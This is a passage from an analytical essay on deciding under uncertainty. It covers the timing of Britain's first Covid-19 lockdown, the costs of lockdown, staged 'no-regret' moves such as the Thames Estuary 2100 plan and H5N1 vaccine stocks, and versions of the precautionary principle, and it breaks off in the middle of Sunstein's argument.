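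In its 2021 review, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought the WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier. The panel also found that most countries spent February waiting to see what would happen, so an earlier declaration might have changed little. The WHO had no stronger formal alarm to raise as the virus spread. Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and the word got far more attention than the declaration had, although it had no legal meaning under the regulations.

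WHO member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The changes took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, as the United States did in July 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require a stronger coordinated international response. Unlike the 2009 influenza declaration, which depended on spread alone, the new level also depends on the burden on hospitals.

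The WHO could have raised such an alarm in February 2020, because a high risk is enough to justify one. But it would not have resolved the committee's disagreement in January over whether to raise the existing alarm. Negotiators discussed an earlier, lower alert but left it out of the final text.

### What governments knew before they acted

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on political decisions in November 2025. The full report is Hallett (2025), *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), a post on a local blog, reprints the part of the executive summary that covers the first lockdown. Four unknowns mattered most:

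| | Early to mid-February 2020 | 23 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Sustained in China; extent in Britain unknown | Cases doubling every three to four days; true number of infections unknown |
| Severity | About 1% of infections fatal, on an early estimate | Similar estimate, still uncertain |
| Spread without symptoms | Suspected, with conflicting evidence | Likely, but its share of infections unknown |
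| Hospital capacity | At risk in the official worst case | London's intensive care units on course to fill within ten days |

Severity was the clearest of the four. Researchers at Imperial College London published their first estimate of the fatality rate in the second week of February. It was about 1%, with a range of 0.5% to 4%. Ministers had also heard that up to 80% of the population could catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. In a population of 67 million, those figures imply about 540,000 deaths. Even if the worst case had only a 10% chance, the expected loss was 54,000 lives. According to the Inquiry, ministers knew about the worst case but did not appreciate that it was becoming more likely.

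The official modelling committee did not include a fatality estimate in its consensus statement until March. In a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an Imperial modeller blames the delay on a rule that several independent groups had to produce comparable estimates first. The modeller also puts the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. At that rate, infections would double at least four times in the 19 days between 11 February and 1 March. Checking estimates against one another guards against errors like the mistaken report of fresh glass in Guadeloupe, but in a fast epidemic it can use up much of the time available to respond.

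Spread without symptoms was harder to judge. Public Health England had a paper on the question, *Are asymptomatic people with 2019nCov infectious?* (2020), by 29 January. The next day German doctors reported that a visitor from China had infected colleagues while she felt well, but it soon emerged that she had had mild symptoms. The Inquiry criticises officials for failing to assume that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Officials could easily have planned on that assumption, even though nobody could yet prove it.

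The warning signs in January were weaker than the executive summary suggests. The summary refers to thousands of cases outside China by the end of the month, but the WHO had counted 106. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett calls February "a lost month". This criticism is stronger, because the virus was spreading rapidly in Italy by the end of that month. Neither the cabinet nor COBR, the government's crisis committee, met during the mid-February school holidays, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair COBR until 2 March.

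British officials lacked the tests to see how far the virus had spread. There were 39 official cases when the government published its action plan on 3 March, but a rough calculation from later deaths suggests that about 30,000 people had caught the virus by the start of the month. Almost 300 people had died by 23 March, and the calculation assumes that 1% of infections are fatal and that death comes about three weeks after infection. With infections doubling every four days, the total would have reached about a million by 23 March.

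### Britain's plan to wait for the peak

The action plan was to contain the virus by tracing and isolating cases, and then to delay its spread with social distancing. It was based on plans for influenza and on the assumption that these measures could slow the virus but not stop it. In early March the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the government's main source of scientific advice, recommended delaying restrictions until nearer the peak.

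One reason was to keep the restrictions short. Another was a fear that people would not comply for long, which the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had expressed. The Inquiry says this idea of "behavioural fatigue" had no basis in behavioural science.

Waiting can make sense if a government can restrict contact only once and only briefly. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* finds that total infections are lowest if such restrictions start close to the epidemic's peak. If they start too early, most people are still susceptible when they end, and the epidemic returns. But lowering the peak or delaying infections until better treatments arrive requires an earlier start. The case for waiting therefore depended on assumptions about how long restrictions could last and what they were meant to achieve.

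British modellers were studying short measures too. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* first modelled 12-week restrictions starting six weeks before the expected peak. It also warns that a single national start date can be too early in some places and too late in others. Timing restrictions around the peak requires officials to know how far away it is, and Britain was about to stop community testing for lack of capacity.

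By Friday 13 March, SAGE had concluded that there were several times as many cases as it had thought. Modelling indicated that hospitals would be overwhelmed even with self-isolation and social distancing. On Monday 16 March the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact and whole households to isolate if one member had symptoms. It closed schools, pubs and restaurants from 20 March and announced the lockdown on 23 March.

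Ministers still did not know whether the advice was working. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes a private letter to the prime minister, from the day before the lockdown, complaining about crowded shops and public transport. Crowding in a few areas was weak evidence of how much contact people were having across the country, but better evidence would have come too late. People who need hospital treatment for Covid-19 are usually admitted a week or two after infection, so admissions on 23 March mostly reflected behaviour before the advice.

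The same lag meant that the decision had to be made earlier. London's intensive care units were about ten days from full, so new restrictions would start to relieve them at about the time they ran out of beds. Waiting another week therefore had little option value, because little useful evidence would arrive, and the loss from delay was high. Hospitals "coped, but only just", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on healthcare (2026).

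### New Zealand acted on 102 cases

New Zealand required almost all arrivals to isolate from 16 March and closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March. On 23 March, its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, announced a lockdown to begin two days later. The country had 102 cases and no deaths, and Ardern pointed out that Italy had once had only 102 cases too. Officials had just found two cases that they could not trace to travel.

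The strictest stage of New Zealand's lockdown lasted just under five weeks. By 8 June the government had lifted nearly all domestic restrictions, and 22 people had died of COVID-19 in a population of five million. England eased most of its restrictions on 4 July, after a first wave that killed about 48,000 people.

New Zealand is remote and has far fewer travellers than Britain, and its first confirmed case came on 28 February, four weeks after Britain's. These advantages gave Ardern time to watch Italy and read the British modelling before the virus had spread widely. By 23 March, Britain may have had a million infections, and no lockdown could have eliminated them in five weeks.

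The comparison with New Zealand is better evidence about compliance. Whitty and Vallance had worried that people would tire of restrictions, and sceptics of earlier action argue that the public obeyed only because the deaths had already frightened them. New Zealanders largely stayed at home before anyone in the country had died. But they had seen the news from Italy, and a government acting in February would not have had that example.

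### How many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* says that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that this would have cut deaths in England up to 1 July by about 23,000 (48%). The figure comes from evidence by Neil Ferguson of Imperial College and a paper by Knock and colleagues (2021), who fitted a transmission model to English data.

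In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, the British statistics regulator, wrote to the Inquiry objecting to the executive summary's statement that modelling "has established" this reduction (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). Two critics of lockdowns, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, had made a similar complaint, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded the point about wording but said the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, not just one model.

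Knock and colleagues estimate that an earlier lockdown would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, but their range for the second figure is 15,900 to 38,400. An earlier lockdown could therefore have prevented about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths, or 21% to 67% of the first-wave total.

The regulator's second point matters more. Ferguson confirmed that the model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. To save 23,000 lives, the government would have had to issue its advice on 9 March and order the lockdown on 16 March. The Inquiry calls 13 March the "watershed", when advisers realised how far the virus had spread. So the estimate assumes a government that had better information or was willing to act without it. Connah replied that the clarification "does not change the position", but it means the estimate applies to moving both measures earlier, not the lockdown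 alone.

A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose infections doubled every four days until 16 March and halved every two weeks once the lockdown began. The gain from an earlier lockdown then depends on what infections were doing in the week between:

| Infections from 16 to 23 March | Reduction if only the lockdown comes a week earlier | Reduction if the advice also comes a week earlier |
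|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four days | 70% | 70% |
| Doubling every eight days | 50% | 70% |
| Steady | 21% | 70% |
| Already halving every two weeks | 0% | 70% |

If voluntary measures were already working well, ordering people to stay at home a week sooner would have saved few lives, but starting all the measures sooner would still have saved many. The 70% is higher than the Inquiry's 48%, probably because the example leaves out complications such as outbreaks in care homes, which do not necessarily follow infections elsewhere.

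The best-known American estimate also concerns a whole package of measures. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, used reported infections and deaths, and data on people's movements, to estimate how transmission changed in each US county between 15 March and 3 May. They then reran the model with the same falls in transmission starting earlier. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' summary of the paper (2020) reports that acting one to two weeks earlier would have avoided 62% of infections and 55% of deaths (range 46–62% for deaths). In the preprint, these are the results for acting one week earlier, which would have avoided about 36,000 deaths.

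German data imply an even larger effect. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning and colleagues (2020) simulated strict restrictions with three start dates: 16 March, five days before it and five days after it. According to the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a five-day shift changed total cases at least threefold. This follows from Dehning and colleagues' estimates that infections initially spread at a rate of 0.41 a day and people recovered at a rate of 0.12. Cases therefore grew at a rate of 0.29 a day and doubled every 2.4 days, so a five-day delay would multiply infections by about four.

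These studies agree partly because they all assume that the same measures would have caused the observed fall in transmission if they had begun earlier. If people were reacting to deaths and alarming news as well as to government measures, an earlier announcement might have changed their behaviour less. New Zealand's experience weakens this objection but does not remove it.

### Separating lockdowns from everything else

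Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, question whether governments needed full lockdowns to reverse waves of infection. Simon Wood had earlier used daily deaths and the typical delay between infection and death to estimate when people were infected, and concluded that infections in England had probably begun to fall before the lockdown. If so, Britain was in the bottom row of the table above, and the advice and closures of the previous week were mostly responsible for the decline.

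Knock and colleagues, whose model also used hospital and antibody data, concluded instead that only the lockdown consistently brought the reproduction number below one, the level below which an epidemic shrinks. The two methods differ by a matter of days on the timing of the peak in infections. The delay between infection and death varies widely from person to person, so deaths show only roughly when infections peaked.

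Sweden's first wave subsided without a stay-at-home order. The country banned large gatherings and relied heavily on advice. But by the summer it had roughly ten times as many deaths per head as Norway, which had closed schools and many businesses in mid-March. Sweden therefore shows that a wave can end without a lockdown, but it is weaker evidence that lockdowns make no difference.

Even if Wood is right, British ministers could not have known it on 23 March, because the fall in infections would not have shown up in deaths until April.

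The dispute also affects the Inquiry's view that milder restrictions before 16 March might have made a lockdown shorter or, "conceivably", unnecessary. That is plausible if Wood is right, because milder measures would then have been enough. If Knock and colleagues are right, those measures would only have slowed the epidemic, and the government would still have needed a lockdown later. The Inquiry relies on Knock and colleagues for its estimate of deaths, so it cannot easily be confident that a lockdown was avoidable. Its more modest claim, that an earlier start would have left time to find out whether the milder measures were working, holds in either case.

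Researchers have tried to separate the effects of different measures by comparing places that introduced them at different times. *Evaluating Effectiveness of Public Health Intervention Strategies for Mitigating COVID-19 Pandemic* estimates separate effects for lockdowns and stay-at-home orders in US states. Five days after they began, lockdowns had lowered the reproduction number by 0.60 and stay-at-home orders by 0.015, the latter too little to distinguish from zero. The stay-at-home estimate rose to 0.13 after seven days. A measure introduced after others may look weak because the earlier ones have already removed most of the contact between people.

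*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* finds that the timing of American orders had a modest effect overall on how soon cases and deaths peaked, but the places that acted last took much longer to reach their peak. Orders may do much less good after a certain date, though places that acted late may also have differed in other ways.

Johns Hopkins' review of *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* criticises Pei and colleagues for treating all restrictions as one, and adds that the results apply mainly to densely populated areas. Grouping the restrictions matters less for deciding when to act than for deciding which ones to impose. A government with a package of restrictions ready can use such a study to judge the harm from a week's delay, but not to decide whether it could leave schools open.

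### The costs of lockdown

The Inquiry accepts that lockdowns delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses, damaged mental health and worsened inequality. It also finds that the UK's governments did not examine these effects closely enough beforehand and had no plan for ending the first lockdown. A British minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the country was still paying back its pandemic debt and that hospital waiting lists remained a long-term problem, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th March 2026* (2026).

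Some of the best evidence on school closures comes from the Netherlands, where pupils take national tests twice a year and had taken one set just before schools closed. Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) found that pupils made little or no progress during eight weeks at home, even though most had good internet access. Children whose parents had little education lost the most. Making up for the missed lessons is harder than reopening a school, which a government can do within days.

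Wood and colleagues compare the total cost with the lives saved. They subtract recorded deaths from the roughly 500,000 British deaths predicted with minimal restrictions, which leaves at most about 300,000 lives saved. At ten years of life each, that is three million years of life. They put extra borrowing and lost output at £1 trillion or more, so each year of life saved cost about £333,000. The health service normally pays no more than about £30,000 per year of life for a new drug.

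That comparison counts the cost of the whole pandemic response, including losses that would have happened without any legal order. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021) compared American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Customer visits fell by 60%, but legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. If the same share held in Britain, the orders would have caused about £117 billion of the £1 trillion. But dividing that smaller cost by all the lives saved would be just as misleading, because people who stayed at home by choice also prevented infections. A larger role for voluntary behaviour means that lockdown had both smaller costs and smaller benefits.

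Wood and colleagues also warn that economic damage shortens lives. After the 2008 financial crisis, the gap in life expectancy between the richest tenth of areas in England and the rest widened by the equivalent of 9 to 12 million years of life across the UK. If the pandemic response did similar harm, it would have taken more years of life than it saved. The comparison shows that the risk is large enough to take seriously, but not how much of the widening the crisis caused. An uncontrolled epidemic would also have damaged the economy.

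For the decision in March 2020, the relevant cost is that of one more week of restrictions. British output in April was about a quarter lower than in February, a loss of roughly £11 billion a week. If an extra week saved 23,000 people with ten years left to live, each year of life cost about £48,000. Across the range given by Knock and colleagues, the figure runs from £34,000 to £108,000. The central estimate is above the health service's usual limit but below the £60,000 that Treasury guidance then used for a year of life in good health. These figures leave out lost schooling and assume that a lockdown begun a week earlier would still have ended on the same date. If it had also ended a week earlier, the extra economic cost would have been close to zero.

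## Staged, reversible and no-regret moves

In February 2020 the British government could have expanded testing without deciding whether to impose a lockdown. A small early step like this costs money if the threat fades, but leaves a government better prepared if the threat grows. Officials often use "no-regret", "low-regret" and "reversible" interchangeably to describe such steps, although a step can be one of these and not another.

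### Five kinds of move

| Kind of move | What makes it one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Its other benefits cover its cost even if the catastrophe never comes | Repairing flood walls that are already below standard |
| Low-regret | Its net cost is small beside the loss it might prevent | Vaccinating a few thousand farm workers against bird flu |
| Reversible | Undoing it later costs little | Closing the Thames Barrier for one high tide |
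| Information-gathering | Its result could change the decision | Sending a spacecraft to survey an asteroid |
| Option-preserving | It keeps a later response available or effective | Keeping a vaccine seed strain ready |

The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of London's tidal flood defences, found 2.5% of them below their target condition. Repairing those defences is a no-regret move because it is useful even at today's sea level. Raising walls already in good condition by half a metre is not, because the extra height would help only if the sea rises.

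Vaccinating 10,000 farm workers is cheap but irreversible. It still counts as low-regret because the likely harm is small. The 1976 rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome was about one case per 105,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly a one in ten chance of a single case among these workers.

Closing the Thames Barrier before a dangerous tide is reversible, because the gates open again afterwards. But each closure causes some delay to ships, adds wear that reopening the gates does not undo, and leaves less time for maintenance. The Environment Agency therefore sets a limit of 50 closures a year on average.

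A survey spacecraft may also do useful science, which is one reason the US benchmark for considering one is only a 1% chance of impact. Barbee and colleagues thought a mission to 2024 YR4 would be valuable even if astronomers ruled out a lunar impact. Such a mission is a no-regret move only if the science alone is worth the price. If a $69 million survey produced $50 million worth of science, it would be a low-regret move with a net cost of $19 million. If its results arrived after the last launch date for a deflection mission, they would still have scientific value but would be too late to inform the decision to launch.

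A seed strain is a version of a dangerous flu virus that grows well in eggs or cells, and manufacturers need one to start making vaccine. The WHO's laboratories prepare seed strains for threatening bird flu viruses in advance. Having one ready saves several weeks if a government decides to order vaccine, though it has little other use and doesn't help predict whether a pandemic is coming.

### How much to pay to keep a response available

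In the two-period example (a 2% chance of losing 1,000, and a response that costs 10), waiting for a perfect test cost an expected 14.2 when the late response was only 30% effective, so acting now was the better choice for the government.

Suppose, however, that it can pay 1 now for a step that keeps the late response 90% effective, such as training vaccinators or buying land. The expected cost of waiting is then

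1 + 0.02 × (10 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 3.2.

This holding payment makes waiting much cheaper than acting now. Prepared waiting costs 2.2 before the payment, and responding immediately costs 10, so the payment is worthwhile up to 7.8. An official who compared prepared waiting only with unprepared waiting, which costs 14.2, would put the limit at 12. That official might approve a payment of 11, for a total of 13.2, which is more than the cost of responding immediately.

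The limit depends on the probability:

| Probability of the catastrophe | Act now | Wait unprepared | Wait prepared, before the payment | Most that the payment can be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 10 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 6.0 |
| 1.4% | 10 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 8.4 |
| 2% | 10 | 14.2 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| 5% | 10 | 35.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 71.0 | 11.0 | 0 |

Holding payments are worth most when the government would otherwise find it hard to choose between acting and waiting, which happens here at a probability of about 1.4%. Above about 9%, even a free holding step would not justify waiting.

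Preparations can also fail, leaving the late response no better than before. If the step costs 1, it needs at least a 43% chance of working for prepared waiting to beat acting now. Some preparations must also be paid for every year. If each year costs 1 and the test result has a fixed chance of arriving each year, that chance has to be at least 13%. Otherwise, the government should expect to spend more on waiting than the response would have cost.

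### Adaptive pathways

Some threats develop over decades and need a series of responses. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for planning such a series without first agreeing on a forecast.

Planners begin by asking under what conditions each possible action would stop meeting its target, and when those conditions would arrive. Haasnoot and colleagues call the conditions an adaptation tipping point and the date the action's sell-by date. For example, a flood wall that gives enough protection until the sea has risen by 50 cm has the same tipping point in every scenario, but its sell-by date is 100 years away if the sea rises by 5 mm a year and 50 years away if it rises by 10 mm a year.

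Planners then choose signposts, which are measurements to track, and set a trigger value for each that starts the next action. The trigger must leave enough time for the work. If raising the wall takes 15 years, work must start by the time the sea has risen 42.5 cm at the slower rate, or 35 cm at the faster one. A trigger based only on sea level therefore has to allow for the fastest plausible rise.

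The resulting map looks like a metro map, with actions as lines and tipping points as stations where planners must switch to another action. In one illustration, the existing policy fails after four years. Of the four possible replacements, two last the rest of the century in every scenario, one lasts about five years, and the fourth lasts the century in all but one scenario. Choosing the fourth is a gamble, but the map shows which actions would still be available if it failed. The finished plan lists what to do now, how to prepare now so that later actions stay possible, and what to monitor.

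Some actions prevent others. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. If the government responds to rising seas by installing bigger pumps and keeping the lake at its present level, it rules out raising the lake to store more water for dry summers.

### London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The Thames plan, first published in 2012, was one of the first large plans of this kind. It covers the Thames Barrier and 330 km of walls and embankments, which together protect 1.42 million people. The Environment Agency checks ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows and Barrier closures, and updates the plan every ten years. The deadlines for raising the defences can change, but the required heights stay the same.

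The 2021 monitoring review found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by an average of 1.4 mm a year since 1911 but 3.6 mm a year since 1990. The first full update followed in 2023. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, it made these changes:

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls upstream of the Barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
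| Choose how to replace or upgrade the Barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| New or upgraded Barrier in operation | By 2070 | By 2070 |

The deadline for deciding on the Barrier is now ten years earlier because the agency allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction, up from 20. The threat is not arriving sooner, and the date for having the response in operation has not changed.

The update also kept every option for the Barrier open. The 2012 plan had favoured two, but the review found that the costs and benefits of the options were now much closer together. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, including upgrading the present Barrier and building a new one further downstream. Until the agency chooses, it needs rights to the land for all of them. It has marked out search areas of 4 and 7 square kilometres in a part of the estuary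 where demand for land is very high. The substantial drawback is that even land for options the agency later rejects will be unavailable for other uses for years.

The plan now faces a hard test. In August 2026, the same month the agency published the summary of its 15-year monitoring review, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Officials had told ministers that the gates were closing more often than planned. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion.

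If it does take 30 years, the decision deadline falls between 2020 and 2030, so it may already have passed. Even 2030 is ten years before the deadline in the plan. Closures may reach the agency's limit of 50 a year by 2035, but the higher upstream walls that would let it close the gates less often are not due until 2050. Raising those walls sooner might therefore allow more time for the larger decision, as would the agency's plan to stop using the Barrier against smaller river floods in west London.

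Delaying a £20 billion project by ten years is worth about £5.8 billion at the 3.5% discount rate that the British government normally uses. But that saving is quickly lost if the old Barrier becomes unreliable before the new one is ready, since the homes in the protected area alone are worth £321 billion.

Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*, found that the method helped the British and Dutch governments approve long-term plans and keep options open. Several of them had worked on those plans and so were partly judging their own work, but they are frank about the difficulties. Pathways work best for gradual trends such as sea level rise. River floods vary so much from year to year that a change in their size could take three or four decades to detect. The Dutch also had to suspend work on timing their next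 freshwater measures because the government's targets were too vague to show when the existing measures would fail.

Tracking several signposts can help planners decide when to act. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* points out that the Dutch monitor sea-level projections, how often storm barriers close and how much sand their beaches need. In London, wear on the Thames Barrier may force a decision before sea level does.

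### Preparations against H5N1 influenza

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed nearly half of the people with confirmed infections since 2003, though mild cases are easy to miss. In March 2024 American officials found it in dairy cattle. Within about a year the United States had recorded 70 human cases and one death. Most of the cases were mild and among farm workers, and there was no sign of sustained spread between people.

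Governments took very different steps:

| Government | Step | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Bottling 4.8 million doses from bulk stocks in 2024, with a later target of 10 million | Kept in reserve |
| United States | $766 million for Moderna to develop an mRNA vaccine | Cancelled in May 2025 |
| European Union | Joint purchase of 665,000 doses for 15 countries, with an option on 40 million more | Deliveries began in 2024 |
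| Finland | Vaccination for about 10,000 people at high risk | Began in mid-2024 |
| United Kingdom | Purchase of 5 million doses, announced in December 2024 | Bought for a reserve |
| Canada | Purchase of 500,000 doses, announced in February 2025 | Split between the provinces and a federal reserve |

Bottling the American doses in advance removed a delay that had been an argument against storing vaccine in bulk in 1976. The US government also pays for flocks that lay eggs all year, so the slaughter of roosters no longer sets a deadline for manufacturers. But the government did not offer the vaccine to farm workers, because most cases were mild and officials considered the risk to the general public low.

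Finland did vaccinate its workers, although nobody there had caught the virus. H5N1 had spread through Finnish fur farms in 2023, and the health authorities wanted to protect people who handled infected animals. Fewer human infections would also give the virus fewer chances to adapt to people. The two governments were partly answering different questions. Although a low risk to the public is a good reason not to vaccinate everyone, it is a weak reason to leave out people who work with infected cows.

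None of these stocks could protect a whole country. Each person needs two doses, so 10 million doses would cover about 1.5% of Americans. Most people would have to wait for new vaccine matched to the pandemic strain. Producing it in eggs takes months, and bird flu could kill the hens that lay them. The Moderna contract was meant to shorten that wait, because manufacturers can make mRNA vaccines faster and without eggs. It also gave the government a right to buy doses.

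The health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cancelled the contract, saying that mRNA technology was under-tested and that continuing was not scientifically or ethically justifiable. The same day, Moderna reported that in a trial of about 300 adults, 98% had antibody levels that researchers associate with protection. This is encouraging but does not prove that the vaccine prevents disease, and the trial was too small to detect rare side effects. The contract would have paid for a large trial, which would have addressed the department's doubts about testing.

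The cost-loss rule gives a rough break-even probability for spending the full $766 million. Suppose a severe pandemic would cost the United States $1 trillion, a sixteenth of what the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated for Covid-19, and that faster vaccine would prevent an extra 5% of that loss. The spending would then break even at a pandemic probability of about 1.5%, or 3% if the vaccine had only a 50% chance of working. The department objected to the vaccine and did not argue that a pandemic was less likely than this, so the disagreement was mainly over whether the holding payment would buy an effective response.

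The option partly survived after the United States gave up its right to buy. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, agreed to provide up to $54.3 million for a large trial planned for early 2026. In return, Moderna promised poorer countries a fifth of its output in a pandemic.

The CDC ended its emergency response to H5N1 in July 2025, after animal infections had fallen and the country had gone months without a human case. Scaling back was easy to justify on that evidence, and it was easy to reverse because routine surveillance continued. Cancelling a vaccine programme is harder to reverse, because the lost time cannot be recovered once a pandemic starts.

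### How staging can fail

Early steps can create pressure to take later ones. In an experiment, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) gave some buyers of theatre season tickets an unexpected discount. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price attended about 4.1 plays on average, compared with 3.3 for those who had paid less. Governments also face pressure from organisations and contractors that depend on the next stage. *Explaining the adaptation gap in Dutch coastal risk management through lock-in mechanisms* lists sunk costs, institutions and habits among the reasons a country sticks to familiar defences. The Moderna cancellation shows that governments can resist this pressure, at least when a new administration distrusts the project.

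Momentum isn't always harmful. Bloemen and colleagues worried more about too little momentum, with local authorities and businesses losing interest in a plan whose later steps might never happen. In a survey of the Dutch programme, 43% of respondents were worried about keeping the ability to adapt once the programme moved from planning to construction.

Temporary measures can also outlast their purpose. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that could last only 12 days without parliament's approval. Parliament extended it six times, and it ended almost two years later, when a new law made several of the emergency powers permanent. An end date is therefore weak protection if legislators find it easier to renew a measure than to let it expire. Japan's megaquake advisories have ended on schedule after a week, but they restrict nobody and give no agency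 powers it might want to keep.

A cheap step can also replace the decision it was meant to prepare for. Suppose the government in the two-period example makes its holding payment of 1 and expects the test result next year, but the result is late. Another payment and another year's wait still cost 3.2, compared with 10 for acting, so it pays again. After eight years of this, it has spent 8 and still expects to lose another 2.2, which is more in total than acting at the start would have cost. Each payment looked sensible because the government kept believing that the result was a year away. A useful safeguard is to write down when the result is due and reconsider the whole plan if it is late. It also helps to decide in advance how to use the result, because Armero had its hazard map in time but officials had not settled what to do with it.

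The Dutch can add more or less sand to their beaches each year as the sea rises, so they hardly need a trigger. Some other responses don't work in parts. A half-built flood barrier doesn't keep the sea out, and half the push needed to deflect an asteroid may only move the impact to another country. Governments can stage the design work, surveys and land purchases for these responses, which may make the final commitment smaller and later, but they still have to make it all at once, possibly before the evidence is clear.

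## Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle

When a response cannot be split into stages, a government may have to commit to all of it while scientists still disagree about the threat. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such situations. It entered German environmental policy in the 1970s, and by 2002 at least fourteen international documents contained versions of it, according to legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002). The versions differ so much that a policy can satisfy one and break another.

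### The Rio and Wingspread texts

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", for which "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to put off cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Principle 15 rules out one reason for delay but doesn't oblige a government to act, and a government can still reject a measure because it costs too much.

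In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if some cause-and-effect links remain unproven. It also puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

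The weight of that burden depends on the standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that a proponent need only show safety to some agreed level, not with absolute certainty. Even that can be hard for rare harms. A trial would need about 315,000 volunteers and no cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome to show with 95% confidence that a vaccine's risk of the syndrome is below the 1976 rate of one in 105,000. But having to demonstrate safety gives a company a reason to study its product, which it may prefer not to do if it can sell the product until somebody proves harm.

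The philosopher Neil Manson observed in 2002 that all versions share a three-part form. The damage condition states what kind of harm counts, the knowledge condition states how much evidence there must be, and the remedy states what to do when a threat meets both conditions. The first two parts together work like a trigger, but in words instead of a probability. The table applies this form to four versions, including a 1994 declaration by a European marine conference and the strong version that Sunstein criticises:

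| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty | Do not use uncertainty to delay cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects unproven | Take precautions; the proponent must prove safety |
| Seas at Risk, 1994 | A serious enough worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |
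| Sunstein's strong version | Possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Speculative but scientifically plausible | Regulate, even at high cost |

Wingspread is stronger than Rio in all three parts, since it covers minor harms, drops the requirement that measures be cost-effective and shifts the burden of proof. The Seas at Risk version covers a narrower range of harms than Wingspread but has a harsher remedy. "Weak" and "strong" are therefore loose labels, and two people who both support a strong principle may disagree about whether to ban a particular chemical.

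### Whether the weak version changes anything

Sunstein calls the weak versions a truism, since people buy smoke detectors without being sure of a fire and no sensible government waits for certainty before it regulates. He still sees some use in stating them, because nearly a fifth of Americans in one poll opposed any costly step on global warming "until we are sure" that it was a problem. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon objects that if a weak version merely permits precautions, a government could comply with it without ever taking any.

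Daniel Steel, whose 2014 book is the most developed defence of the principle, replies that a rule like Rio's limits how governments may decide. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a cost-benefit analysis that needs numerical probabilities cannot produce a recommendation when nobody can supply them. If officials use no other method, uncertainty leads to inaction, which the rule forbids.

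Steel seems right that the weak version can matter, but only when uncertainty is the real obstacle. In early 2020 British officials failed to plan for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19, partly because the evidence conflicted. A rule like Rio's would have disallowed that reason. It would have helped much less at Armero, where the Colombian government was worried that a false alarm would be expensive and politically damaging.

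The weak version in the Rio Declaration also rules out uncertainty only as a reason to delay a response. It doesn't cover uncertainty as a reason to continue one, which is how Theodore Cooper used it in July 1976 when he told President Ford that nothing had changed about swine flu.

### How the strong version forbids every option

Sunstein argues that the strong version gives no guidance at all. The argument runs as follows:

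1. The strong version forbids any step that might harm health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative.
2. Leaving an activity unregulated might cause such harm.
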